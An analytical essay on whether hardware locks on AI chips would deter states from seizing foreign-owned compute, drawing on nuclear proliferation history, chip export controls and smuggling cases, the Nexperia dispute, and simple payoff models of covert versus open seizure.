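There is some indirect evidence that monitoring helps deter states. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, even though reactors bring them technically closer to a bomb. He argues that this is because the programmes attract monitoring that can detect weapons work, and because they make the state more vulnerable to sanctions.

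### States that never start

The best evidence that states give up comes from Nicholas Miller's work on American sanctions. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made sanctions against nuclear proliferators much more credible. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that sanctions have since failed to halt programmes already running, but the threat of them has deterred other states from starting. He bases this on a statistical analysis of states from 1950 to 2000, a dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

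Miller argues that leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they begin, so those who depend most on American trade and protection tend not to begin. The governments that go ahead are mostly isolated ones with little to lose, and they usually carry on when the United States sanctions them.

This makes deterrence hard to measure. Suppose 40 governments would start a bomb programme if nobody threatened them, and the threat of sanctions persuades 30 to drop the idea. The other ten start anyway, and sanctions later stop one of them. In the public record, sanctions fail nine times out of ten, although the policy prevented or stopped 31 of 40 possible programmes.

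The record would look the same if only ten governments had ever wanted a bomb, in which case the policy stopped one of them. Researchers cannot tell these possibilities apart by counting failures. They have to ask which states start programmes, and whether dependent states became less likely to start one once the threat was credible, as Miller finds they did.

In *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), reviewers of Miller's later book mostly accept this result. Matthew Fuhrmann infers from it that there would be far more than nine nuclear powers today without American policy. But Julia Macdonald notes that supplier countries also began restricting sales of nuclear equipment in the mid-1970s, which makes the effect of sanctions hard to isolate. Andrew Coe argues that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which cooperated with the United States to prevent proliferation.

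States can also stop for reasons unrelated to prevention. Sweden and Switzerland both explored nuclear weapons until the late 1960s. In Switzer's account of the book, they held back because they were unsure that a bomb would make them safer, and foreign interference was not the main obstacle. Shaw adds that Narang's cases leave out most of the world's states, which never seriously considered a bomb, so the cases cannot show why those states abstained.

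Secret programs also make the count incomplete. If a government began secret work and quietly abandoned it, outsiders may never have learned of it. Some states that seem to have been deterred may have tried in secret and failed, and others may still be working in secret.

A state can also give up and later go covert. Taiwan depended on American protection, so in the 1970s it promised the United States that it would stop work that could lead to a bomb. It later resumed some of this work in secret. The United States needed a spy, Chang, to find this out, and it made Taiwan close its research reactor after he left in 1988.

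### Iraq after Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before.

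In her account, some Iraqi scientists were exploring ways to get a weapons option before the attack, but Saddam Hussein had not committed to a dedicated programme. The reactor was also poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French engineers and IAEA inspectors would have monitored it. After the attack, Saddam put money and political support behind secret uranium enrichment.

The new programme was inefficient. Narang told Shellenberger that the Iraqis tried many enrichment methods in the 1980s and had little success. By 1991 Iraq had not made enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Braut-Hegghammer nevertheless concludes that Iraq was very close to being able to build nuclear weapons, and other governments had badly underestimated its progress.

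If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the attack lengthened the delay and strengthened the motive, while the secrecy that followed reduced the exposure. It is hard to know how much the attack contributed, because Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran, which might have pushed Saddam towards a bomb anyway.

A lock would probably provoke less anger than an air strike, because it does nothing until somebody tries to use the chips without approval. The case better indicates what might happen if keyholders bombed or sabotaged a data centre that they only suspected a state of planning to seize. Such an attack could turn the state's vague interest into a secret programme.

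### North Korea's long exposure

North Korea had reason to expect both delay and trouble. In the late 1970s, to depend less on foreign suppliers, it chose a reactor design that needed neither enriched uranium nor heavy water, a special coolant that few countries sold. By the mid-1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union had noticed the suspicious work. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (Miller and Narang, 2018) reports that inspectors in 1992 found gaps in North Korea's declaration and signs that it had removed equipment from a plutonium plant.

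In 1994 the American defence secretary, William Perry, said publicly that a military strike was possible if diplomacy and sanctions failed. China opposed sanctions because it feared they might bring down the North Korean government and send refugees into China. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, more than twelve years after Perry's warning.

In the earlier model's terms, North Korea had a long exposure but a very low stopping rate. Others knew about the programme for two decades, but those who could have stopped it were unwilling to accept the consequences of doing so. A ten-month lock would likewise be of little use if the keyholders spent those months disagreeing about sanctions.

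North Korea also changed its method when others blocked its first one. Under the Agreed Framework, its October 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium facilities and accepted inspections. By the late 1990s it was secretly acquiring equipment for uranium enrichment, with help from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. This was displacement to the route that Narang considers easier to hide.

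The United States had meanwhile fallen behind on its side of the deal. It delivered fuel oil late, was slow to start building the promised power reactors, and lifted few sanctions. Miller and Narang think this may help explain why North Korea turned to enrichment, though they also say that enrichment violated at least the spirit of the deal. Miller (2019) later recommended that sanctions relief be prompt and meaningful, because a state has little reason to keep a bargain that brings it few benefits. Keyholders who promised a state computing power and then delayed the approvals would likewise give it little reason to keep its side of the bargain.

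### Iran and the limits of stopping short

Iran secretly built an enrichment plant at Natanz, which an opposition group exposed in 2002. American intelligence agencies later judged that Iran halted its organised weapons work in 2003. But Iran kept enriching uranium, and in 2009 Western leaders revealed another hidden plant under a mountain at Fordow.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran deliberately used delay and exposure. Its American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, compared with two or three months before the deal. Inspectors would watch for any attempt, and other governments would have that year to respond. In return, Iran received sanctions relief. In Narang's argument, as Shaw describes it, delay can also give a country's domestic politics time to change. The deal was meant to strengthen Iranians who doubted that a bomb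 was worth having.

The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, largely in view of the inspectors. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if it enriched the material further. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies had said they did not believe Iran was building a weapon.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined the attack on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and at the end of the year inspectors still could not verify where the enriched uranium was. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

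For two decades, then, Iran stayed close to a bomb and let others see much of what it was doing. It did not give up and, as far as outsiders could tell, did not hide a full bomb programme. Fear of attack may well have kept it from going further, but the attacks came anyway. Other governments may conclude that stopping just short of a bomb offers little protection.

The attacks have also changed the reasons for and against secrecy. Uranium already enriched to 60% needs relatively little further enrichment for a weapon, and a state could do that in a small hidden plant. Khamenei had publicly rejected nuclear weapons on religious grounds, so his death may have removed one source of disagreement among Iran's leaders. But the attacks also showed how much Israeli and American intelligence knew about Iran's sites and scientists, and anyone ordering secret work would have to expect informers.

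### How chips differ from bombs

Plutonium and enriched uranium last for thousands of years or more. A government that gets the bomb ten years late still gets most of what it wanted, so in the earlier model the bomb's value decays at a rate close to zero. A state that seizes chips to lead the world in AI could lose half the value of the seizure if it is delayed by four to eight months. Nuclear history probably understates how much delay would deter such a state. It is a better guide to how delay would affect a ruler who wants only to run existing AI models.

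A state that secretly builds a nuclear weapon is also much safer once it has one. Shaw quotes Narang's view that the weapon can protect a government almost indefinitely, since few states would attack a nuclear power. Seized compute might not protect its new owner in this way, and other states could still bomb the data centre after the chips were working.

Seizing compute is harder to hide than building a bomb, because the state takes something that already exists instead of building something new. A state can hide a half-built enrichment plant, but it can hardly hide soldiers in a foreign-owned data centre. It could keep only the preparation secret, and that might need no more than a small laboratory and some chips. A later section covers whether others would notice such a laboratory and whether the work would be worthwhile.

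Of the factors in the nuclear cases, dependence on other countries probably applies best to AI compute. A host country that needs foreign suppliers for its next chips resembles South Korea, which had a lot to lose by defying the United States. A major power with its own chip factories is closer to a sprinter, because it may not expect anyone to stop it and so would have less reason to hold back or hide.

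In one nuclear case, the host country has finished weapons on its own soil under another country's locks. Narang told Shellenberger in 2018 that the United States kept about 50 nuclear bombs in vaults at Incirlik, an air base in Turkey. He said their safety features are designed to delay unauthorised use but cannot prevent it. During the 2016 coup attempt, some people worried about the bombs because the Turkish base commander reportedly belonged to the movement accused of the coup. Nobody is known to have tried to take them. That could be because of the locks, but American troops also guarded the vaults, and Turkey relied on the United States for its defence.

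## What do export controls and disputes over chips show?

In several disputes, one government withheld chips, or something needed to make them, and others responded. None of these disputes involved locked AI chips, and a government took control of a foreign-owned firm in only one.

### How smuggling replaced legal workarounds

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed two chips with slower connections, the A800 and H800, which stayed just within the limits, and Chinese companies bought them legally. A year later the United States tightened its definitions to cover these chips. Aarne and Petrie observe that widespread smuggling then replaced the legal workarounds.

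The timing of the smuggling fits. An early report, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, found smuggling only "to a limited extent". Allen told a congressional committee in *Written Testimony* that he knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources had told him large operations were under way by early 2024. The biggest scheme that American prosecutors have charged also began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

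Some of the growth in smuggling would probably have happened even without the tighter rules. Demand for AI chips was rising fast, and the H100, the chip that smugglers mainly carried in 2024, had been off limits since 2022.

Many buyers seem to have accepted a weaker legal chip instead of turning to smugglers. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to comply with the new rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States restricted the H20 as well in April 2025. Those chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, compared with Epoch's median estimate of 159,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2024.

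The H20 restriction was a second test of displacement. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the restriction was in force. When the United States lifted it in July, grey-market demand seemed to fall. But Nvidia's much faster B200 had become available that spring, and Chinese buyers would have wanted it whether or not the H20 was restricted.

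China's government then restricted H20 imports itself, even though the United States was offering the chips again after cutting them off. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the government allegedly told domestic companies to stop using foreign chips and concentrate on Chinese ones. If keyholders withheld approvals from a member state, it might likewise start building its own chips and care less about their signatures.

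### How much got through?

Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China obtained about 1.2 million more through legal imports and its own production. Smuggling therefore supplied about a third of China's AI compute, though the 90% range implies a share from about a fifth to more than half.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It first added up publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Scaling that total up to account for undetected smuggling gave a median estimate of about 530,000. Epoch also separately multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handled, which gave a median of about 700,000.

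Both methods depend on guesses. Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch based its central figure of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the chips allegedly smuggled. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed.

Other estimates are of similar size, but they are not independent. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch also borrowed part of its method from CNAS. For more direct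 evidence, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that the data are patchy and probably unreliable.

Smuggling replaced only part of the compute that export controls kept from China. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia used to say that China accounted for 20 to 25% of its data-centre sales. If China had obtained 20% of the world total, it would have had about 4.4 million H100-equivalents. Legal imports and domestic production gave it 1.2 million, so smuggling closed only about a fifth of the gap. This is a rough calculation, partly because China makes some of its own chips only because of the controls.

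Smuggled chips also cost more. In one case in Epoch's data, a broker charged $230 million for chips that had cost $180 million. In another, the price roughly doubled, from about $50 million to $103 million. Buyers paid these prices even though Nvidia provides no service or support for smuggled systems, so the lack of support clearly does not make the chips worthless, though it may make them harder to run.

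### Exposure that came too late

Smuggling usually starts with a legal sale. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. He installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Setting up a shell company typically takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, but investigators can take years to uncover what it has done.

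The Super Micro case worked similarly on a much larger scale. According to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors charged a senior vice president and two others in March. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China. According to the indictment, one of the men helped stage dummy servers for an American inspector in December 2025. He pleaded guilty in October 2026. Allen describes smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines before an inspection.

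The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) covers the arrest of Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of sending servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. According to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, the servers were shipped in 2023 and 2024, but Lui was not arrested until 1 October 2026. In September 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of newer B300 chips. Maruccia had written after an earlier set of arrests that the smuggling had effectively ended.

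The Megaspeed investigation has been slow too. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* describes a US government statement from November 2026 that announced no charges, although the Commerce Department had begun investigating in 2024 and checked the company's premises in June 2025. According to the statement, there were 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

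Most of these cases came to light after the chips were probably already running. Epoch says that detecting smugglers is easier than intercepting their shipments, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier deals. But its list omits attempts known to have failed, so it can't show how often officials stopped a shipment in time.

Punishment also falls mainly on brokers abroad, who are the wrong people to punish if the aim is to deter a state. They take most of the legal risk because selling restricted chips is legal inside China. The penalties can also be light. Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reports a sentence of one year and one day.

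Most of the known buyers and brokers seem to have been private, although prosecutors say Lui sold to the Chinese government. The smuggling figures are therefore mainly evidence about companies willing to pay for more compute. A government planning a seizure would have more money and better spies, but it would also have more to lose if others found out.

Today's smuggled chips work as soon as somebody installs them. A chip that needed a fresh licence every few days would be much less useful to a smuggler, and CNAS lists licensing among the ways to prevent the use of smuggled chips. Such locks might reduce smuggling considerably. But smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of chips, so a state could easily get a few hundred to practise on.

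American policy loosened while the prosecutions continued. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) reports that in December 2025, officials revealed a large smuggling case, Operation Gatekeeper, on the same day that President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. Chinese companies have less reason to smuggle chips if they can buy good ones legally. Epoch says it is unclear how much the looser rules will increase legal shipments.

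### Would China want chip plants that did not work?

A state might also hold back from seizing equipment that would stop working once taken. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. To print the finest patterns on those chips, TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable these machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan.

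Even without a remote switch, an occupier would struggle to run the plants. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. The machines need regular maintenance, and China could not force ASML's engineers in the Netherlands to provide it.

Jared McKinney and Peter Harris went further in *Broken Nest*, an article published in 2021 in the US Army War College's journal. They doubted that the United States could still deter an invasion of Taiwan by threatening to defeat it, so they proposed ensuring that holding Taiwan would hurt China, in part by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. An automatic mechanism set up in advance could make the threat more believable, and the United States could plan to evacuate the engineers.

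The main objection is that China does not want Taiwan for its chips. The Communist Party has claimed the island since 1949, nearly four decades before TSMC was founded, and its reasons include nationalism and Taiwan's military position. If Beijing valued Taiwan at 100 and the chip plants accounted for 10 of that, destroying the plants would still leave 90. Country A, by contrast, seized the data centre for its compute, so a working lock would remove nearly all of the centre's value to it.

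Destroying TSMC's plants would also hurt the defenders. American companies get most of their AI chips from TSMC, while export controls already keep Chinese companies from buying many of the best ones. If China mainly wanted to weaken the United States, it might even benefit from the plants' destruction. Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, said in 2022 that there was no need to blow up the plants because they could not run without foreign parts and equipment.

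Remote disabling is easier to threaten because ASML could presumably reverse it after the crisis. But an occupier could also bargain for that reversal. China might offer to resume chip exports to the rest of the world if ASML switched the machines back on, and car makers and electronics companies would press their governments to agree. A lock on AI chips has the same weakness if other countries depend on the seized data centre.

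China has not invaded Taiwan, but it had not done so before 2024 either. An invasion would risk war with the United States, require a difficult sea crossing, and could leave China with useless factories. Outsiders cannot tell how much the machines in those factories matter to China's leaders.

### What happened when the Dutch took control of Nexperia?

Nexperia is a chipmaker in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes simple, cheap chips for cars and consumer electronics. In September 2025 the Dutch government took power over the company's decisions. This is the closest real case to a host country seizing foreign-owned compute.

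| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | The United States extends export restrictions to firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies, which affects Nexperia |
| 30 September 2025 | The Dutch economy minister invokes the Goods Availability Act |
| 4 October 2025 | China bans exports of certain products from Nexperia's Chinese operations |
| 31 October 2025 | China revokes the ban |
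| 19 November 2025 | The Dutch minister suspends his order |
| 11 February 2026 | A Dutch court orders an investigation and keeps Nexperia's Chinese chief executive suspended |

The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's supply. The government feared that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and money abroad. It had last used the act in 1952. *Netherlands suspends administrative order against Nexperia* (Zhong, 2025), a report in a Chinese state-run newspaper, adds that the order was meant to last a year.

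The minister could control Nexperia's decisions in Nijmegen but not its factory in China. DW explains that Nexperia makes components in Europe, sends them to China for finishing, and ships them back to European customers. China's export ban, which Nexperia announced that October, therefore cut off the finished chips. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda had to halt production of some cars and that Mercedes-Benz was among the companies looking for other suppliers.

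Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) dates the end of the ban to 31 October, after a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The Dutch minister suspended his order less than three weeks later. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called the suspension a constructive step, taken after talks with China about restoring supplies.

The export ban probably helped persuade the Dutch government to step back, but a wider trade deal that the United States and China had just made, which covered Nexperia, may also have contributed. The Dutch also gave up less than it might appear, because the measures in a separate court order stayed in force. That order, requested by members of Nexperia's own board, had suspended Zhang and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee.

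China retaliated within four days of the Dutch order, whereas American prosecutors took years to charge many of the chip smugglers. When a seizure is open, others know whom to respond to and when. China also had an effective response ready, because the factory was on its territory and China only had to order it to stop exporting. This suggests that keyholders could also respond quickly, since they would only have to refuse to sign. But China's speed did not deter the Dutch government, which either didn't expect the export ban or thought the intervention was worth it.

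The ban hurt car makers that had no part in the dispute, which made it powerful but hard to sustain. Keyholders who refused to sign would mainly hurt the seizer, so they could hold out for longer. Holding out would be harder if the seized data centre had been serving hospitals and companies in other countries, because those countries' governments might want a quick settlement.

Nexperia's Dutch headquarters and its Chinese unit have been in conflict since October 2025. The Chinese unit complained that the headquarters had cut off its supply of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are made. In a statement of 31 August, Nexperia (2026) confirmed that it had no control over the Chinese entities. According to Infobae's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026), the Dutch company accuses Wingtech of building an independent, competing supply chain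 in China and is claiming $2 billion in damages. If the accusation is true, the Chinese side used the standoff to replace what the Dutch side had withheld. Simple chips like Nexperia's are much easier to replace than AI chips, but a long delay would give any state that seized AI compute time to try to replace what it was denied.

The courts have not settled the dispute either. Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, in China. On 2 November 2026 a court in Dongguan barred several Nexperia companies and managers from selling shares, assets or intellectual property. Nine days later a Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech will appeal and believes the ruling has no legal effect in China.

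Wingtech says the court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia proposed splitting the company, with Wingtech keeping the Chinese operations and outside investors taking a majority of the rest. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny planning a split but are asking investors whether they would buy a stake. More than a year after the Dutch order, neither side controls the whole company.

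### What would a host gain by seizing AI chips?

The Gulf states are the obvious place to ask this question about AI chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

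Analysts have mostly worried that China would benefit from these projects, either because chips were diverted there or because Chinese companies rented time on them. They have also warned that American AI companies could become dependent on Gulf electricity and money. Seizure by the host gets less attention, and there seems to be no published estimate of what a seizure would be worth.

The hardware alone is probably worth little to a rich host. One order in the Lui indictment was for 27 servers at a total of about $7.6 million, or roughly $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight. At that price, the 50,000 chips in country A's data centre would cost about $1.8 billion. Abu Dhabi's state investment funds hold far more than that in American assets, which the United States could freeze. The host would also lose access to the next generation of chips, and the faster chips improve,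 the more that loss would matter.

A host might gain more from what the chips were running than from the chips themselves. If an American company ran its best models on them, the host might copy the weights, or threaten to cut off the company's customers unless the United States made concessions.

Gulf companies also own some of the chips already, but they must follow conditions that the United States attached, such as limits on who may use them. A host could break those conditions without sending in soldiers, by secretly letting a restricted customer use the chips.

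The Megaspeed case suggests that this kind of leak is the more immediate risk. By Bloomberg's count, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's sites. That left about 50,000 unaccounted for, as many as in country A's data centre, without any military action. A Chinese company may not need to move chips at all, since Epoch notes that American rules generally let Chinese customers rent computing power outside China.

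A host that expected to lose its access anyway would, like Japan in 1941, have less reason to hold back from seizing the compute. If the United States stopped approving new chips and threatened to withdraw its companies' staff, the host might act before the engineers left. Today's chips would keep running for a while without the engineers' help, as buyers of smuggled chips have found.

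## Can locks make a secret route more rewarding?

A host that seized today's AI chips could run them almost at once, so it would gain little by preparing in secret. If the chips were locked, it could avoid months of exposure by secretly working out how to bypass the locks before seizing them. A lock that made open seizure unattractive might therefore lead some states to prepare covertly instead.

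Locks may also make success more valuable. If the same limits apply to everyone's chips, the first state to break its own locks can train models that its rivals cannot.

### Ways to cheat and ways to catch a cheat

Aarne and Petrie describe several covert ways around flexHEG, the design that seals each chip in an enclosure with a guarantee processor. The number of chips a state needs depends on its aim. Training a forbidden model takes many chips, running or adjusting such a model takes only a few, and copying a powerful model out of the protected system may take a single compromised device.

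| Covert option | What the state does | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret tampering | Works on locked chips inside a known data centre | Random inspections, tamper-resistant cameras |
| Diverted chips | Reports locked chips as lost and moves them to a hidden site | A register of owners, location checks, refusing licences for missing chips |
| Hidden stocks of unlocked chips | Keeps older chips off the register, or makes new ones without locks | A census of existing chips, factory inspections, intelligence work |
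| Compromised production | Has a weakness built into new locked chips | Foreign overseers in the factory, tests on random samples |

A state that diverts chips can claim it lost them by accident, but Aarne and Petrie point out that this excuse works only if chips go missing fairly often. The lock helps against such diversion because the other keyholders can refuse licences for the missing chips, which are then useless until somebody breaks their locks.

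Locks do nothing about hidden stocks of unlocked chips, which could be large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch also identified the buildings that housed 15% of the total, though it looked only for large facilities and used public sources. Governments that could demand sales records would probably find many more of the chips.

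Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A state could therefore spread 50,000 chips across ten sites of 5,000. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of about this size could jointly carry out a large training run. But every extra site needs staff, power and cooling, and could expose the others. If each site had a 0.5% chance of discovery per month, the chance of at least one of the ten being found would be about 5% per month. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblowers and checks on who has handled each chip could still reveal small sites.

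*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train a model on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but only under demanding conditions. Other states would be most likely to notice during construction, because they could track the ships that lay power cables and because few companies make suitable pressure vessels.

The random testing described earlier is one check on compromised production. If inspectors test one device in every 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 flawed devices. Each flawed device has a 99.9% chance of not being tested, so the chance that none of the 1,000 is tested is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Aarne and Petrie give the right percentage, but their footnote describes the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ as the probability that no flawed device is sampled, when it is the probability that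 at least one is.

If inspectors recognise only half of the flawed devices they test, the chance falls to 39%. With just 200 flawed devices and perfect recognition, it is 18%. Sampling is therefore much better at stopping a state from compromising a whole data centre than at stopping it from getting a few chips it can misuse.

Aarne and Petrie would also give each customer a random selection of devices. A state that compromised 1,000 devices and bought 5% of the output would then receive only about 50 of them. To get 10,000, it would have to compromise about 200,000, and sampling would almost certainly reveal that. Aarne and Petrie conclude that production would probably not be the easiest part of the system to attack.

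Several of these checks do not exist yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready various measures are. Inspecting data centres, tracking shipments, protecting whistleblowers and spying all get the top rating, which means they face no technical obstacle. Secure location tracking built into chips and verifying that new chips contain the specified mechanisms both get the lowest rating.

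The small laboratory where country A practised on two hundred chips would be the hardest thing to find. At about a kilowatt per chip, it would use a fiftieth of the power that satellites can reliably detect. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for people instead, for instance by noticing when AI researchers suddenly change their behaviour or by investigating companies that look like fronts. To find a laboratory that breaks locks, agencies would want to watch hardware engineers.

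### When would secret preparation pay?

The earlier decision model compared complying only with open seizure. To add a covert route, suppose A works in secret for M months, with a monthly chance h that others discover the work, which would cost A an amount F. If they do not, A seizes the chips and needs only t more months to get them running. The covert route is then worth

p·[V·exp(−d(M + t) − st) − K(1 − exp(−st))] − F(1 − p) − C

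where p = exp(−hM) is the chance of staying hidden until the seizure, and the other letters mean the same as before.

Suppose A needs twelve months of secret work and another half month after the seizure. The chance of discovery is 3% a month, so A has a 70% chance of staying hidden, and it loses 20 if discovered. If A stays hidden, a year of decay and a small risk that others stop it in the last two weeks reduce the prize from 100 to about 51. Subtracting 2.4 for the expected loss from being stopped leaves 48.5, and 70% of that is about 34. A also expects to lose 6 from early discovery and gives up 5 upfront, so the covert route is worth about 23.

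Complying is worth 20 and an open seizure with a six-month delay is worth 13. The lock deters A from seizing the chips openly, but A does better by preparing in secret than by giving up. The margin is small, and fairly modest changes reverse it:

| Change to the example | Value of the covert route |
|---|---|
| No change | 23 |
| The monthly chance of discovery is 6% | 8 |
| Early discovery costs 50 | 14 |
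| There is a one-in-four chance that the work fails and A returns to complying | 18 |
| The secret work takes two years | −3 |
| Five and a half months of work remain after the seizure | −9 |
| The prize does not lose value while A prepares | 52 |

The −9 is what A could expect if it had to unlock 10,000 chips one at a time, as in the earlier example. A lock with no reusable flaw therefore discourages both routes, while a lock with such a flaw may discourage open seizure but leave the covert route attractive.

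A might lose much less from early discovery than from a failed seizure, because it could say its laboratory was doing ordinary security research. Governments that hid nuclear programmes also often expected a mild penalty. In this example, keyholders could deter A by making it expect to lose 30 if they found the laboratory. The keyholders would have to agree in advance that secretly breaking locks is a serious violation, even if nobody has seized anything.

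The 52 shows a weakness in the calculation. The other rows assume that the prize loses value throughout the year of preparation, as it would if A had only its present chips. But an ordinary member of the agreement would keep receiving new locked chips, so its data centre might be as valuable after a year as at the start. The covert route would then be worth about 29 even with a 6% monthly chance of discovery, which is still better than complying.

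The formula also leaves out what A gains from the agreement while it prepares. A state that prepares in secret keeps its approved computing and trade until it is caught, whereas one that seizes openly loses both at once. If the payoff of 20 from complying arrives evenly over five years, a year of pretending to comply adds between 3 and 4 to the value of the covert route.

With the original numbers, A no longer gains from the covert route once the chance of discovery reaches about 3.5% a month, or 34% over the year, so inspectors would not have to be nearly certain of catching it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds something similar in a model of two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. In Gan's main example, a country with a 32% chance of being caught in time gains nothing by cheating. The payoffs in both calculations are invented, so the similar percentages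 are a coincidence. Gan also notes that a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success, so this level of detection offers little protection if its leaders misjudge the odds and cheat.

Nobody knows how likely a secret project is to be discovered. Evidence from nuclear programmes and chip smuggling suggests that outsiders often learn of such projects, but sometimes only after years. A twelve-month project in a small laboratory might well finish before outsiders learn of it.

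### Aarne and Petrie's model of a stable agreement

Country A wanted the compute in one data centre. A major power might want to win a race for advanced AI, which is the case Aarne and Petrie model. Two rival states or blocs have agreed to limit their AI development, and each can either keep the agreement or secretly break it. If one breaks it and the other finds out, both race without limits. The agreement holds if

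U(W)·(1 − P(doom))·P(W|D) < 1

where

- U(W) is the value of winning the race, compared with a value of 1 for an agreement that both sides keep
- P(doom) is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins the race.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both valued at zero, so the left side of the formula is the expected value of breaking the agreement first, and the right side is the value of keeping it.

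Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might value winning at 1.5 and expect at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these numbers, U(W)·(1 − P(doom)) is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. The agreement holds if P(W|D) is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74, so a state would need nearly three-to-one odds of winning to gain by cheating.

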